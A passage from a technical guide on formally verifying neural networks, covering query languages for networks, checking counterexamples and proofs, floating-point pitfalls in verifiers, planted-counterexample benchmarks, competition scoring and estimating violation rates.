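| 30×30 | 1,005,584 | 0 | 81.54% | not tested | not tested |

The network with only binary parameters is about 14 percentage points less accurate on German signs than the next one. Part of this gap may come from its smaller images and different architecture, and without an ordinary network for comparison, nobody can tell exactly how much binarising reduces accuracy. Still, a few real-valued parameters seem worth keeping. They make up about 0.1% of the parameters in the first two networks, and a SAT encoding can absorb them into its thresholds. Binarising shrinks the largest network from 7.1 MB, at 32 bits for every parameter, to about 230 kB, at one bit per binary parameter.

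The other experiments used digits reduced to 10×10 black-and-white pixels, which makes counting easier but removes detail that a classifier could use. The networks' accuracies of 76% to 88% reflect both this loss of detail and their binarised weights.

A network with binarised weights can still be hard to verify. The traffic sign networks take full-colour photographs, with up to 12,288 brightness values, and the queries allow every value to change. In 2025, α,β-CROWN was the only tool to score on this benchmark, and it scored only by finding counterexamples. None of the seven ranked tools was designed to translate binarised networks into clauses, so the result doesn't show how well a SAT solver would have done.

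## Questions that need nested quantifiers

Most queries so far ask whether some input meets a condition. Some questions need both "there exists" and "for all", with one inside the other. For example, a rejected loan applicant may ask for the smallest change that would get the loan approved. The answer must be an approved input, and every other approved input must be at least as far from the applicant's original input. A single search can find an approved input, but it can't show that it is the nearest.

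### The nearest input with another label

Such an input is known as a counterfactual. If a is the reference input, d is the distance, and A(x) and B(x) are the scores at x, the nearest counterfactual on the small network is an x with

B(x) > A(x) and for all y: if B(y) > A(y), then d(x, a) ≤ d(y, a)

For the reference input (0.6, 0.2), no such x exists. B can't win within a radius of 0.3, but it can win within any larger radius, for example at (0.6, 0.51) or (0.6, 0.501). So for every input where B wins, there is another one closer to the reference where B also wins.

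If both score comparisons use "≥" instead of ">", the answer is (0.4, 0.4), at a distance of 0.2. The scores tie at this point, and many programs would still output A, so the applicant's changes would not change the decision. Requiring B to lead is safer. If the lead must be at least 0.1, the shortest distance is 0.35, and every point with x2 = 0.55 and x1 between 0.55 and 0.95 is an answer. There are many answers because the ℓ∞ distance counts only the largest change, so x1 can move by up to 0.35 without increasing the distance.

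*Query languages for neural networks* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2024) defines a counterfactual as the input x nearest to a reference input such that F(x) > 0.9, where F is the network's output. This formula has no answer on any ReLU network unless the reference input already meets the condition. The output of a ReLU network changes continuously, so if F(x) is above 0.9, it is still above 0.9 after a small enough step towards the reference input, and x is not the nearest such input. Replacing ">" with "≥" fixes the formula.

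### First-order logic over the reals

The formula for a counterfactual belongs to first-order logic over the reals. Its variables stand for real numbers, and it has addition, multiplication, comparisons, "and", "or", "not" and both quantifiers. To ask about a network, the user adds a symbol F for the network's function. The network is a black box in this language, because a formula can use its output for any input but can't mention its nodes. Grohe and colleagues and Grohe (2026), in *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models*, express many common questions this way:

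- Robustness near a: for all x, if d(x, a) < ε, then |F(x) − F(a)| < δ.
- Irrelevance of the first of two inputs: for all x1, x1′ and x2, |F(x1, x2) − F(x1′, x2)| ≤ ε.
- Slope s at the point c, for a network with one input: for all ε > 0 there exists δ > 0 such that for all x, if 0 < |x − c| < δ, then |(F(x) − F(c))/(x − c) − s| < ε.

A verifier can check the first two by searching for a counterexample, which for irrelevance is a pair of inputs. The third switches between "for all" and "there exists" twice.

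On the small network, let F be A's lead over B, with both inputs between 0 and 1. Changing only x1 can move the lead by up to 1, and changing only x2 can move it by up to 2. So x1 counts as irrelevant only if ε is at least 1, and x2 only if ε is at least 2.

A related formula measures how much each input matters at a given point by finding the smallest change to that input that noticeably shifts the output. At the reference input, shifting the lead by at least 0.5 requires raising x2 by 0.35. No change to x1 is enough, because with x2 at 0.2 the lead stays between 0 and 0.6.

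The slope formula can also show where a slope doesn't exist. With x1 fixed at 0.6, the lead has a slope of −1 until x2 reaches 0.4, then −2 until 0.6, and then −1 again. At 0.4 and 0.6, no number s makes the formula true.

### Decidable, but costly

Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide every formula of first-order logic over the reals. Such an algorithm can replace each formula with an equivalent one that has no quantifiers, which leaves only arithmetic. For example, on the small network, "there exists an x1 between 0 and 1 for which B beats A" is equivalent to "x2 > 0.5".

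This also works when the formula contains a ReLU network, because the logic can define F node by node, joining each ReLU's on and off cases with "or". So the slope, robustness and counterfactual questions are decidable for these networks.

The time needed to answer a fixed question is polynomial in the length of a quantifier-free description of F, but it grows exponentially as variables and quantifiers are added. The description can also be very long. A layer of two ReLUs can fold the range from 0 to 1 in half and stretch it back to full length, which doubles the number of linear pieces. Twenty such layers have 40 ReLUs and produce more than a million pieces. Describing the network node by node keeps the formula short but adds a variable for every node. Grohe and colleagues therefore treat this logic mainly as a benchmark for what other query languages can express.

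### The network as a weighted graph

An alternative treats the network as a graph with a weight on each edge and a constant, called a bias, on each node except the inputs. The query language, FO(SUM), is first-order logic with summation. Its variables stand for nodes, so each quantifier ranges over the network's finite set of nodes instead of all real numbers. Queries can add, multiply and divide weights, compare the results, and sum over all nodes that meet a condition. This makes FO(SUM) an abstract version of SQL.

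For the small network, with A's lead as the only output, the edges are:

| From | To | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | h1 | 1 |
| x2 | h1 | −1 |
| x1 | h2 | 1 |
| x2 | h2 | 1 |
| h1 | lead | 1 |
| h2 | lead | −1 |

The bias is −1 for h2 and 0 for h1 and the lead. Let b(u) be the bias of node u, w(v, u) the weight of the edge from v to u, and val(v) the value of input v. These terms evaluate a network with one hidden layer:

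t₁(u) = ReLU(b(u) + the sum of w(v, u)·val(v) over all v with an edge to u)

output = b(out) + the sum of w(u, out)·t₁(u) over all u with an edge to out

At (0.8, 0.6), t₁ is 0.2 for h1 and 0.4 for h2, so the output is −0.2. Each additional hidden layer needs one more term of the same form as t₁, but using the values from the previous layer. The user must therefore know the network's depth when writing the query.

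Gerarts, Steegmans and Van den Bussche (2025), in *SQL4NN*, tried this approach in DuckDB, an ordinary database system. With their tables for nodes, edges and inputs, t₁ can be written as:

```
select e.dst as id,
       greatest(0, n.bias + sum(e.weight * i.val)) as val
from Edge e
join Input i on i.in_id = e.src
join Node n on n.id = e.dst
group by e.dst, n.bias
```

They ran a classifier of handwritten digits this way on a laptop. The same tables can be queried about the network's structure, for example to find nodes whose incoming weights are all close to zero and which could perhaps be removed. A query can also find nodes whose removal barely changes the output at a given input. On the small network at (0.6, 0.2), h2 is such a node because its value there is 0. The black-box logic can't express these queries.

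### What summation can express

A fair comparison of the two languages needs queries that both can express. A query is model-agnostic if it gives the same answer for any two networks that compute the same function. "Is the output ever negative?" is model-agnostic, but "Does the network have more than a million nodes?" is not.

Grohe and colleagues proved that for networks with a fixed depth and number of inputs, FO(SUM) can express every linear black-box query, meaning one that multiplies variables only by constants. This is surprising because FO(SUM) has no variables for real numbers. To prove it, they divide the space of real numbers into finitely many cells, identify each cell by a few nodes, and quantify over the cells.

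Suppose someone asks whether the small network has an x1 such that, for all x2, B does not beat A. The ReLUs switch along the lines x1 = x2 and x1 + x2 = 1, and comparing the scores adds the line x2 = 0.5. These lines meet each other and the sides of the square only where x1 is 0, 0.5 or 1. These three points and the two open intervals between them split the range of x1 into five cells, and within each cell the order of the lines by x2 stays the same.

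| x1 | Values of x2 for which B wins |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| between 0 and 0.5 | above 1 − x1 |
| 0.5 | above 0.5 |
| between 0.5 and 1 | above 0.5 |
| 1 | above 0.5 |

"There exists an x2 for which B wins" is true in the last four cells. "For all x2, B does not win" is true in the remaining one, so the answer is yes, with x1 = 0. A search that tried random values of x1 would almost certainly miss this value. With more variables, the procedure starts with the innermost quantifier and removes one dimension at a time. It has to find the cells of a deeper network layer by layer, so the depth must be fixed.

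FO(SUM) can also express some model-agnostic queries that the black-box logic can't, such as whether an integral is zero. An example is the integral of the lead as x2 goes from 0 to 1, with x1 fixed at 0.6. The lead's slope changes at x2 = 0.4, where h2 switches on, and at x2 = 0.6, where h1 switches off. The query can calculate both points from the weights and then add up the signed areas over the three intervals. These are 0.16, 0 and −0.16, so the integral is 0 and neither class leads on average. Gerarts and colleagues did the same in SQL for a network that approximates a sine wave.

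The proof that the black-box logic can't express integration uses functions that are zero except for narrow spikes of equal size, some pointing up and others down. The integral is zero exactly when there are equally many of each, and first-order logic over the reals can't compare the sizes of two finite sets in general. Integration is useful in practice because SHAP, a popular score for each input's contribution, is based on averages of the output. FO(SUM) can express SHAP for a fixed depth and number of inputs if the inputs are independent and uniformly distributed.

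If network depth is unlimited, the only model-agnostic yes-or-no queries FO(SUM) can express are those with the same answer for every network. For example, it can't express whether F(0) = 0, because a formula can follow only a limited number of edges from any node. Suppose a network contains two smaller networks that compute different functions, each in its own long chain of nodes, and only the left chain is used for the output. Swapping the smaller networks changes the function that the whole network computes. But if the chains are long enough, the formula can't determine which smaller network is connected to the output, so its answer stays the same. A model-agnostic formula must therefore give the same answer for both functions.

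For a fixed depth and number of inputs, these queries are easy in theory. Grohe points out that even "Is the output ever nonzero?" is then in uniform TC⁰, a complexity class within polynomial time. In practice, the number of cells is an obstacle, because a single hidden layer of 100 ReLUs can already divide a ten-dimensional input space into about 19 trillion cells.

### What recursion adds

To evaluate networks of any depth, Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures*, add recursion. In the resulting language, IFP(SUM), a rule can refer to the values it is defining:

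eval(u) = val(u) if u is an input

eval(u) = b(u) + the sum of w(v, u)·eval(v) over all v with an edge to u, if u is an output

eval(u) = ReLU of the same sum otherwise

At first, eval is undefined at every node. Each round fills in the nodes whose predecessors already have values, until nothing changes. The small network needs three rounds, one each for the inputs, the hidden nodes and the output. SQL also supports recursion, and Gerarts and colleagues found that a recursive query evaluated a network of depth 5 faster than five separate steps.

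Recursion combined with multiplication can produce enormous numbers. If a rule starts with 2 and squares the value at each node of a chain, the result after ten steps has 309 digits. The result after 60 steps would take more than 100,000 terabytes to store. Grohe and colleagues therefore also define a "scalar" version, which bans multiplying recursively defined values by each other or dividing by them. Any fixed query in this version runs in polynomial time, and the rule for eval is still allowed.

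The scalar version can express every model-agnostic query that is solvable in polynomial time, as long as the weights stay reasonably small after merging duplicate nodes. Without that condition, even full IFP(SUM) can't express some easily computed queries, such as whether F(1) is an even natural number. This is true even if every weight is 0 or 1, because many edges of weight 1 can act together like one edge with a huge weight, and the language can do only limited arithmetic with large numbers.

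Recursion probably doesn't remove the need for a fixed depth either. Grohe and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether a network with one input and one output is ever nonzero. Earlier hardness proofs needed many inputs, often one per true-or-false variable. The new proof encodes all the variables in the binary digits of one number between 0 and 1, so 0.101 means true, false, true. The black-box logic can express this question as "there exists an x with F(x) ≠ 0". The scalar version therefore can't express every linear black-box query unless P = NP. Grohe and colleagues conjecture that full IFP(SUM) can't either.

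A more powerful extension can build up the cells layer by layer, because it rewrites the whole graph repeatedly and may add new nodes each time. The number of rewrites needed is proportional to the network's depth. Grohe and colleagues call this extension something of a "nuclear option", because with unlimited rewrites it can carry out any computation on graphs with rational weights.

In January 2026, Grohe listed several open questions, including whether FO(SUM) can also express black-box queries that multiply variables, whether the results extend to any number of inputs, and whether some language expresses exactly the model-agnostic queries that are solvable in polynomial time. Grohe also asked for a proof that IFP(SUM) can't express the nonzero question, without assuming that P and NP differ.

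### FOIL: the same idea for true-or-false inputs

*Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (Arenas, Baez and colleagues, 2021) introduced FOIL, short for first-order interpretability logic, for models with true-or-false inputs and a yes-or-no output. Its variables stand for inputs in which some values may be undefined, written ⊥. Its two basic relations are Pos(x), which means that x has no undefined values and the model outputs yes for it, and x ⊆ y, which means that y agrees with x wherever x is defined.

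With these relations, a user can define a sufficient reason, which is a part of an input that guarantees the model's answer whatever the other values are. For the majority neuron from the section on true-or-false inputs, (1, 1, ⊥) is a sufficient reason for 110, because both 110 and 111 give 1. It is minimal, meaning that removing any value from it would lose the guarantee. For example, (1, ⊥, ⊥) is not a sufficient reason, because 100 gives 0.

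A minimal reason is not always the smallest. Suppose a model answers yes if x1 is true or if x2 and x3 are both true. For the input 111, (⊥, 1, 1) is minimal, but (1, ⊥, ⊥) is smaller. Arenas, Barcelo and colleagues (2023) later proved in *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* that FOIL can define minimal reasons but not smallest ones.

FOIL can also express the fairness check for pairs of people described earlier.

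How hard a question is to answer depends on the type of model. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares four questions on three types. In the table, "decision diagrams" means diagrams that test each input at most once on any path. Decision trees are included.

| Question | Decision diagrams | Single neurons | ReLU networks |
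|---|---|---|---|
| Can at most k flips change the answer? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is this a sufficient reason? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k values? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the undefined values give "yes"? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

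The third row shows the effect of a nested quantifier. The question is whether there exists a small set of values such that, for all ways of filling in the rest, the answer stays the same. On a decision diagram, the "for all" part is easy to check, so only the search for the set is hard, while on a ReLU network both parts are hard. Problems of this "there exists, for all" form belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ, and most researchers expect the hardest problems in that class to be harder than NP-complete ones.

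More alternations between "there exists" and "for all" can make a question harder to answer, even on a decision tree. In 2023, Arenas and colleagues showed that for every level of the polynomial hierarchy, where each level allows one more alternation, FOIL contains a query on decision trees that is hard for that level. They then proposed languages that limit these alternations and add a relation that compares how many values two partial inputs define.

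*ExplAIner* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach beyond decision trees. It proves that a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver is enough to check any fixed query in the paper's language, also called ExplAIner. Finding the best explanation, such as the smallest sufficient reason, takes a polynomial number of calls. The guarantee applies if a program can quickly check whether all completions of a partial input get the same answer.

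Shi and colleagues compiled small digit-classification networks into deterministic, decomposable circuits, and that condition holds for these circuits. It isn't known to hold for ReLU networks in general, where the same check is coNP-complete. Someone with a small binarised network could therefore compile it into such a circuit before asking these questions.

### What tools do in practice

The prototypes for decision trees are fast. The 2021 version of FOIL answered each of 60 random queries within 2.5 seconds, on trees with up to 1,000 leaves, but it handled only queries with one kind of quantifier. The 2023 tool takes seconds on trees with thousands of nodes, and it can find the smallest change to an input that changes the tree's answer and the smallest set of input features that guarantees the answer. In one tree trained on handwritten digits, adding a single white pixel to a picture of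 a 3 changed the answer. In another, flipping every pixel in a picture of an 8 left the answer unchanged.

The SQL approach is less mature. Gerarts and colleagues reconstructed the linear pieces only for networks with one input and one hidden layer. Even measuring how much each pixel of a digit affects the output was too slow to do interactively with a single SQL query on a laptop.

For ordinary neural networks, VNN-LIB has no "for all", but users can often replace the nested question with several plain queries. For example, they can find the nearest counterfactual on the small network by repeatedly halving the interval that contains the smallest satisfiable radius. A witness at 0.4 is already known. The query is unsatisfiable at 0.2 and 0.3 but satisfiable at 0.35 and 0.325, so the smallest satisfiable radius lies between 0.3 and 0.325. After ten queries, the interval is about 0.0004 wide,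 and the latest witness is close enough for most purposes. The search requires a verifier because a falsifier can find witnesses but can't prove that a query is unsatisfiable.

For other questions, two searches can take turns. One example is whether some x1 prevents B from winning, whatever the value of x2. The first search might propose x1 = 0.5. The second looks for an x2 that lets B win and finds x2 = 1. The first must then find an x1 that prevents B from winning at x2 = 1, and the only one is x1 = 0. The second search proves that no x2 lets B win when x1 = 0, so the answer is yes after two rounds.

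With real-valued inputs, such a loop may never finish. If it looks for the exact nearest input with label B, the second search can always find a closer one.

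## Checking an answer before relying on it

A search can return a witness, return "unsatisfiable" or run out of time. Running the network once on a witness is enough to confirm it. An "unsatisfiable" answer is much harder to confirm, and even a correct proof may not hold for the program that runs in practice, because computers round numbers. If the search runs out of time, the question remains open.

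### Running the witness

Anyone who receives a witness can check it in four steps:

1. Compare every input value with the limits in the query, without any tolerance.
2. Convert the witness into something the real system could receive, such as an image file with whole brightness levels.
3. Run it through the deployed program, including any rescaling, and ignore the scores that the search tool reported.
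4. Check the condition on the new scores, and check the input limits again, because rounding may have moved the input.

The last step can change the result. Suppose the camera in the earlier small-network example records only whole brightness levels, so the reference input is the photograph (153, 51). At ε = 0.31, a tool might return the witness (0.6, 0.505), which corresponds to levels 153 and 128.775. Rounding the second level to 129 gives x2 = 0.506, which is still within the radius and gets label B. At ε = 0.301, the witness (0.6, 0.5005) has a second level of 127.6. Rounding it up to 128 takes it outside the radius, and rounding it down to 127 changes the label back to A. No photograph is a witness at this radius, because getting label B takes a rise of at least 77 levels and the radius allows only 76.755.

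When an image has thousands of pixels, rounding every value towards the reference photograph keeps the image within the radius but may restore the original label. If it does, another way of rounding may work, or a new search starting from the rounded image.

The competition's organisers also run the network again. Some tools gave no outputs with their counterexamples, or gave outputs that differed from those of ONNX Runtime, the standard program for running ONNX files. Kaulen and colleagues therefore discarded all reported outputs in 2025 and recomputed them from the inputs. Agate's counterexamples failed this check in 2026 because a last-minute bug in the code that processed them had made them invalid. The organisers recorded 955 incorrect or missing results, and Agate finished with a score of 0. Running the network once on each counterexample would have revealed the bug.

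Tolerances can also let a wrong answer pass the check. With ε = 0.3, a tolerance of 0.001 on the limits for x2 would make the input (0.6, 0.501) count as a witness to an unsatisfiable query. Ladner and colleagues explain that tolerances in the older rules could make two contradictory answers both count as correct. Since 2026, a witness has had to meet the input limits exactly. If its recomputed outputs miss the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets full points, but the witness can't be used to penalise another tool that answered "unsatisfiable".

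This compromise probably explains why no tool lost points in a 2026 benchmark on adaptive cruise control, even though at least one query must have received opposite answers from different tools. α,β-CROWN answered all 50 queries, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while PyRAT and Vibecheck each found 17 counterexamples.

### Why "unsatisfiable" is harder to check

Running the network once can confirm a witness, but it is impossible to confirm that a query is unsatisfiable this way, however many runs are made. Better tools probably won't remove this difference. Deciding whether a query about a ReLU network has a witness is NP-complete, so if every unsatisfiable query had a short proof that a program could check quickly, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most researchers doubt.

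Some quick tests can still expose a wrong answer. The user can confirm that the input region isn't empty, as described in the section on writing formulas, and run a strong gradient attack. The user can also give the tool a similar query with a known witness. For example, (0.8, 0.6) is a witness for the small network at ε = 0.4, so something is wrong if the tool returns "unsatisfiable" for that query. Running a second verifier also helps if it doesn't share code with the first.

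### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

Most verifiers treat the network as a function on real numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits and round after each operation. This difference matters on the small network at ε = 0.3, where the query is unsatisfiable but the scores tie at (0.6, 0.5).

| Arithmetic at (0.6, 0.5) | Score A | Score B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| exact | 0.1 | 0.1 | tie |
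| double precision, (x1 + x2) − 1 | 0.09999999999999998 | 0.10000000000000009 | B wins |
| double precision, x1 + (x2 − 1) | 0.09999999999999998 | 0.09999999999999998 | tie |
| single precision, (x1 + x2) − 1 | 0.10000002 | 0.10000002 | tie |

In the second row, the computer rounds x1 + x2 slightly up before it subtracts 1, which changes the label. The proof is correct, but a program that uses double precision and adds in that order has a counterexample. Adding in a different order removes the counterexample.

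Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this can happen with trained image classifiers. They used MIPVerify, a complete verifier that uses a mixed-integer optimiser, and picked 32 images from each of two datasets for which it had verified the label as safe. They dimmed each image until it only just passed the verifier, locating that point to within a ten-millionth of the original brightness. They then used the verifier to find the neighbouring image where the correct label had the smallest lead, made random changes of up to 0.0000002 to that neighbour, and kept those that reduced the lead further.

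Jia and Rinard tested five ways of computing the same network on ordinary processors and graphics processors, for a total of 320 cases. In 82 of them, they found a wrongly labelled image inside a region that the verifier had declared safe. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, was the most vulnerable, with counterexamples in 32 of its 64 cases. The other four methods had between 8 and 18 each. Jia and Rinard deliberately moved each image to the edge of what the verifier would accept, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary photographs.

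Jia and Rinard argue against allowing for rounding by proving the property at a radius of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999. Their reasons are that nobody has shown how large the verifier's error can be, and that a network's designer can magnify it. They built a network that compares a tiny constant score, 0.0000001, with a score that should always be 0. The verifier CROWN proved that the label never changes, but rounding errors in the second score changed it in all five implementations. Multiplying both scores by ten million would make them look ordinary. CROWN went wrong because it merges consecutive layers into one when their ReLUs are always on, and computing the merged layer rounds differently from running the layers one at a time.

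In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) also crafted networks for this purpose. They exploited rounding errors in the verifier's optimiser, so that the robustness it calculated differed from the network's actual robustness.

A verifier with careful arithmetic avoids that attack, but a dishonest designer can exploit the deployed program's arithmetic instead. Suppose a node adds 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216. The exact sum is 1. In single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so adding from left to right gives 0, while adding the two large numbers first gives 1. The designer can make the network reverse its labels whenever this node is 0. A verifier that uses exact arithmetic will correctly find that the node's exact value is always 1, but the proof doesn't hold on a computer that adds from left to right. A verifier that accounts for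 rounding in only one order of addition can make the same mistake.

For networks from a trusted source, a sensible check is to require the right label to lead by a margin much larger than the likely rounding error. This is a guarantee only if someone has calculated a limit on that error for the program in use. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for floating-point rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but they don't say this about graphics processors. Jia and Rinard suggest that developers of such tools should state which implementations the results cover. Another solution is to restrict weights and activations to a coarse grid, so that rounding to the nearest grid point removes the errors. Binarised networks use the coarsest grid, so a proof about their clauses can apply exactly to the deployed network.

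### Choosing "real" in the query

VNN-LIB 1.0 did not let users specify which arithmetic a query was about. The standard therefore allowed a tool to answer a query for real numbers when the user expected an answer about a program that rounds.

In version 2.0, the number type in each declaration determines which arithmetic the query is about. With `real`, "unsatisfiable" is the right answer for the small network at ε = 0.3, regardless of what a particular computer calculates at (0.6, 0.5). Whoever writes the query with `real` openly accepts the risk that the deployed program behaves differently. With `float64`, the query is about double-precision arithmetic, and the right answer depends on the order of the additions, so a tool that ignores rounding can't be trusted to answer it.

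To support a floating-point type, Roy and colleagues' network theory would have to specify the order of operations or allow for every order an implementation might use. Most users will probably choose `real` for now, since most tools reason over real numbers. Cordeiro and colleagues would prefer that tools verify the actual program, or that developers ensure that guarantees about the idealised network also hold for it.

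### Planting counterexamples to test a verifier

Verifiers also contain ordinary programming errors. These are hard to notice on difficult queries, where a tool may report a proof that no other tool can confirm or refute. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, therefore trained networks with counterexamples that they had chosen in advance. A verifier that reports "unsatisfiable" near one of these must be wrong. (SAT ReLU, described in the section on exhaustive search, also has known answers.)

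A planted counterexample is only useful if standard attacks miss it, because most verifiers run an attack first and would stop there. The training therefore has two conflicting aims. At the planted input, the loss is

max(0, score of the right label − score of the wrong label + 0.01)

which reaches zero as soon as the wrong label leads by 0.01. Zhou and colleagues found that a larger lead made the counterexample easier for attacks to find. The second part of the loss is adversarial training, which searches for other wrongly labelled inputs and teaches the network to label them correctly. Training on each new attack tended to undo the effect of earlier ones, so they kept the results of the last 300 rounds and trained on all of them together.

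The inputs are random lists of 10, 25 or 75 numbers, each randomly given one of two labels, and the radius is 0.2 or 0.5. Each network has ten inputs with a planted counterexample and ten without, so developers can't assume that every property is false. After training, Zhou and colleagues attacked each planted region with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 gradient steps, and with other attacks. They dropped any region where an attack succeeded, which left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. In two networks that they examined more closely, the counterexamples lay on average less than 0.001 from inputs with the correct label.

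The table converts their percentages into numbers of wrong "unsatisfiable" answers.

| Verifier | Wrong answers | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | transformers and a network with tanh activations |
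| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | transformers not supported |
| PyRAT | 0 | transformers not supported |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Average pooling replaces each small patch of an image with its average, and a setting called the stride determines how far apart the patches are. Both tools calculated bounds with the auto_LiRPA package, which assumed that the stride always equals the width of a patch. When it didn't, the package silently produced wrong bounds. The developers have since fixed this. Anyone who had compared the two tools would have seen them agree and might have taken that as confirmation. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in its interaction with the Gurobi optimiser, but the exact cause remained unknown.

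A clean result on this benchmark is only somewhat reassuring. PyRAT gave no wrong answers, but it also found none of the planted counterexamples, and a tool that always times out would do equally well. The networks are also small and use few types of layer, so the benchmark would miss bugs in how a tool handles other types.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also return a proof, called a certificate, with its answer, and a much simpler program can check it. For the small network at ε = 0.25, the certificate first splits the proof into two cases, with the second ReLU "on" or "off". For the "on" case, it lists four conditions and a multiplier for each.

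| Condition | Reason | Multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| h1 − h2 < 0 | the query requires B to win | 1 |
| h2 − x1 − x2 = −1 | the second ReLU is on | 1 |
| x1 − x2 − h1 ≤ 0 | a ReLU's output is never below its input | 1 |
| x2 ≤ 0.45 | the radius | 2 |

When the checker adds the multiplied conditions, all the variables cancel and 0 < −0.1 remains, which is impossible. In the "off" case, adding h1 − h2 < 0, h2 = 0 and −h1 ≤ 0 gives 0 < 0. The checker only has to confirm that the conditions come from the network and the query, that the two cases cover every possibility, and that the sums are right, regardless of how the verifier found the multipliers. It can use exact fractions, so that rounding errors in the verifier don't lead it to accept a false proof.

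By Farkas' lemma, suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution, so a search that fixes every ReLU can always end in such a certificate. The certificate can be very large, because each final branch needs its own list of multipliers and a hard query on a large network can have an enormous number of branches. The verifier also has to record where each bound came from as it works.

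Researchers have added proof production to Marabou, but Zhou and colleagues note that such a method is tied to one verifier and can't test most of the others. Ladner and colleagues report that research on proof production is growing, including work by NeuralSAT's developers, and say that a long-term goal is for the competition to require proofs. In 2026 the competition still accepted an answer of "unsatisfiable" without a proof.

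A valid certificate leaves several things unproved. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, so the deployed program, which rounds its calculations, may still behave differently when two outputs are nearly equal. If the checker misreads the ONNX file, the proof is about the wrong network. The query may not express what its author meant to ask. The checker may also contain a bug, though a short program is easier to inspect than a whole verifier.

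Proof assistants such as Agda could reduce some of these risks. Roy and colleagues offer their Agda version of VNN-LIB 2.0 as a foundation for machine-checked proofs that a solver is correct. Such a proof would cover every answer the solver gives, but producing one for a fast verifier with a lot of GPU code would be a major project. Proving a small certificate checker correct seems more realistic.

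### Settling disputes without knowing the truth

For most competition queries, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a tool that reports a violation has to prove it with a counterexample. If the counterexample passes the organisers' check, the tools that answered "unsatisfiable" are wrong; otherwise, the organisers reject the reported violation.

The scoring also discourages guessing. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so one mistake cancels 15 correct answers, and guessing raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 93.75%. On the 2026 version of SoundnessBench, α,β-CROWN gave six more correct answers than Vibecheck, but its one wrong answer left it with 440 points against Vibecheck's 530. The penalties don't show which kind of mistake a tool made, because a missing or invalid counterexample loses as many points as a false proof.

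The rule fails when a tool wrongly reports "unsatisfiable" and no other tool can find a counterexample. According to Zhou and colleagues, this happened in 2023, when Marabou reported that it had verified every property in the ViT benchmark. These answers later turned out to be unsound.

In 2026, ACT reported all 200 ViT properties as proved, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and no tool found a counterexample. ACT's result may be a real advance, but it is surprising because ACT answered only 49 of 200 CIFAR-100 queries, and the scoring can't distinguish an advance from a bug. A counterexample was unlikely because the benchmark leaves out images on which a strong attack succeeds. The result also lowered the other tools' scores, because each benchmark is scored relative to the best tool. α,β-CROWN received only 61.5 of 100 points for ViT, and that shortfall accounts for most of the 56 points it missed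 on the whole regular track. The organisers plan to explore using known answers where they exist, but this won't help with ViT.

### When the tool runs out of time

A timeout says nothing about whether the network has a witness. The user should first check the log, since a crash or an unsupported layer can also end a run without an answer, and more time won't fix either. After that, there are several things to try:

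- **A smaller radius.** A witness found there also answers the original query, because the smaller region lies inside the larger one. A proof covers only the smaller region, but that may be enough for the purpose.
- **Splitting the region.** If any part contains a witness, so does the whole, and if every part is unsatisfiable, so is the whole. Even if some parts time out, the unresolved region becomes smaller. The parts must cover the whole region, including the borders between them.
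- **Another engine.** On the 80 queries about the stability of a drone in the 2026 competition, PyRAT found 8 counterexamples and no proofs, while α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck answered all 80.
- **Another falsifier.** On TinyImageNet, Vibecheck found one more counterexample than the overall winner. A different attack or more starting points may also succeed where the first attempt failed.

If the query still has no answer, the user should report it separately from the proofs and the counterexamples. For the CIFAR-10 network with a radius of 2/255 described earlier, the true share of safe images is at least 66.04%, the share proved safe, and at most 72.62%, which also counts the timeouts as safe. For the wider version of that network, the range is 60.28% to 74.61%. The first network has more proofs, but the ranges overlap, so these results don't show which network is safer.

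## Using found inputs to test and improve a network

A counterexample shows one mistake near one reference input. To estimate how common such mistakes are, a tester can run the same query on many reference inputs and count how many yield a counterexample. Developers can also add the inputs they find to a test suite or use them to retrain the network. How much this helps depends on whether the query describes inputs that matter and on how thoroughly the tool searches.

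### Violation rates

The tester turns the query into a template with blanks for the photograph and its label. Suppose the tester fills it in for 100 photographs, and a verifier finds a counterexample for 30, proves the property for 55 and runs out of time on 15. Then between 30% and 45% of these photographs violate the property, because any number of the 15 undecided ones might have a counterexample.

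Dropping the undecided photographs would give a violation rate of 30 out of 85, or about 35%. But this assumes they resemble the others, which is doubtful because tools tend to time out on harder queries. A tester with only a falsifier would know even less, because with 30 counterexamples and 70 failed searches, the violation rate could be anywhere from 30% to 100%.

If the 100 photographs are a random sample from a large collection, the estimate also has sampling error, and the violation rate for the whole collection lies between about 21% and 55%, with 95% confidence. More photographs would reduce the sampling error, but only a longer search or a better verifier can settle the undecided cases.

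The choice of reference inputs also affects the rate. A photograph that the network mislabels before any change violates the property at radius 0, so the tester should report such photographs separately. Competition results are a poor source of violation rates because proposers select the queries for other purposes. Ladner and colleagues report that the proposers of the CIFAR-100 benchmark removed queries with easy proofs and kept some with counterexamples, about 18% of the total, to help expose unsound tools.

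### Whether the found inputs are realistic

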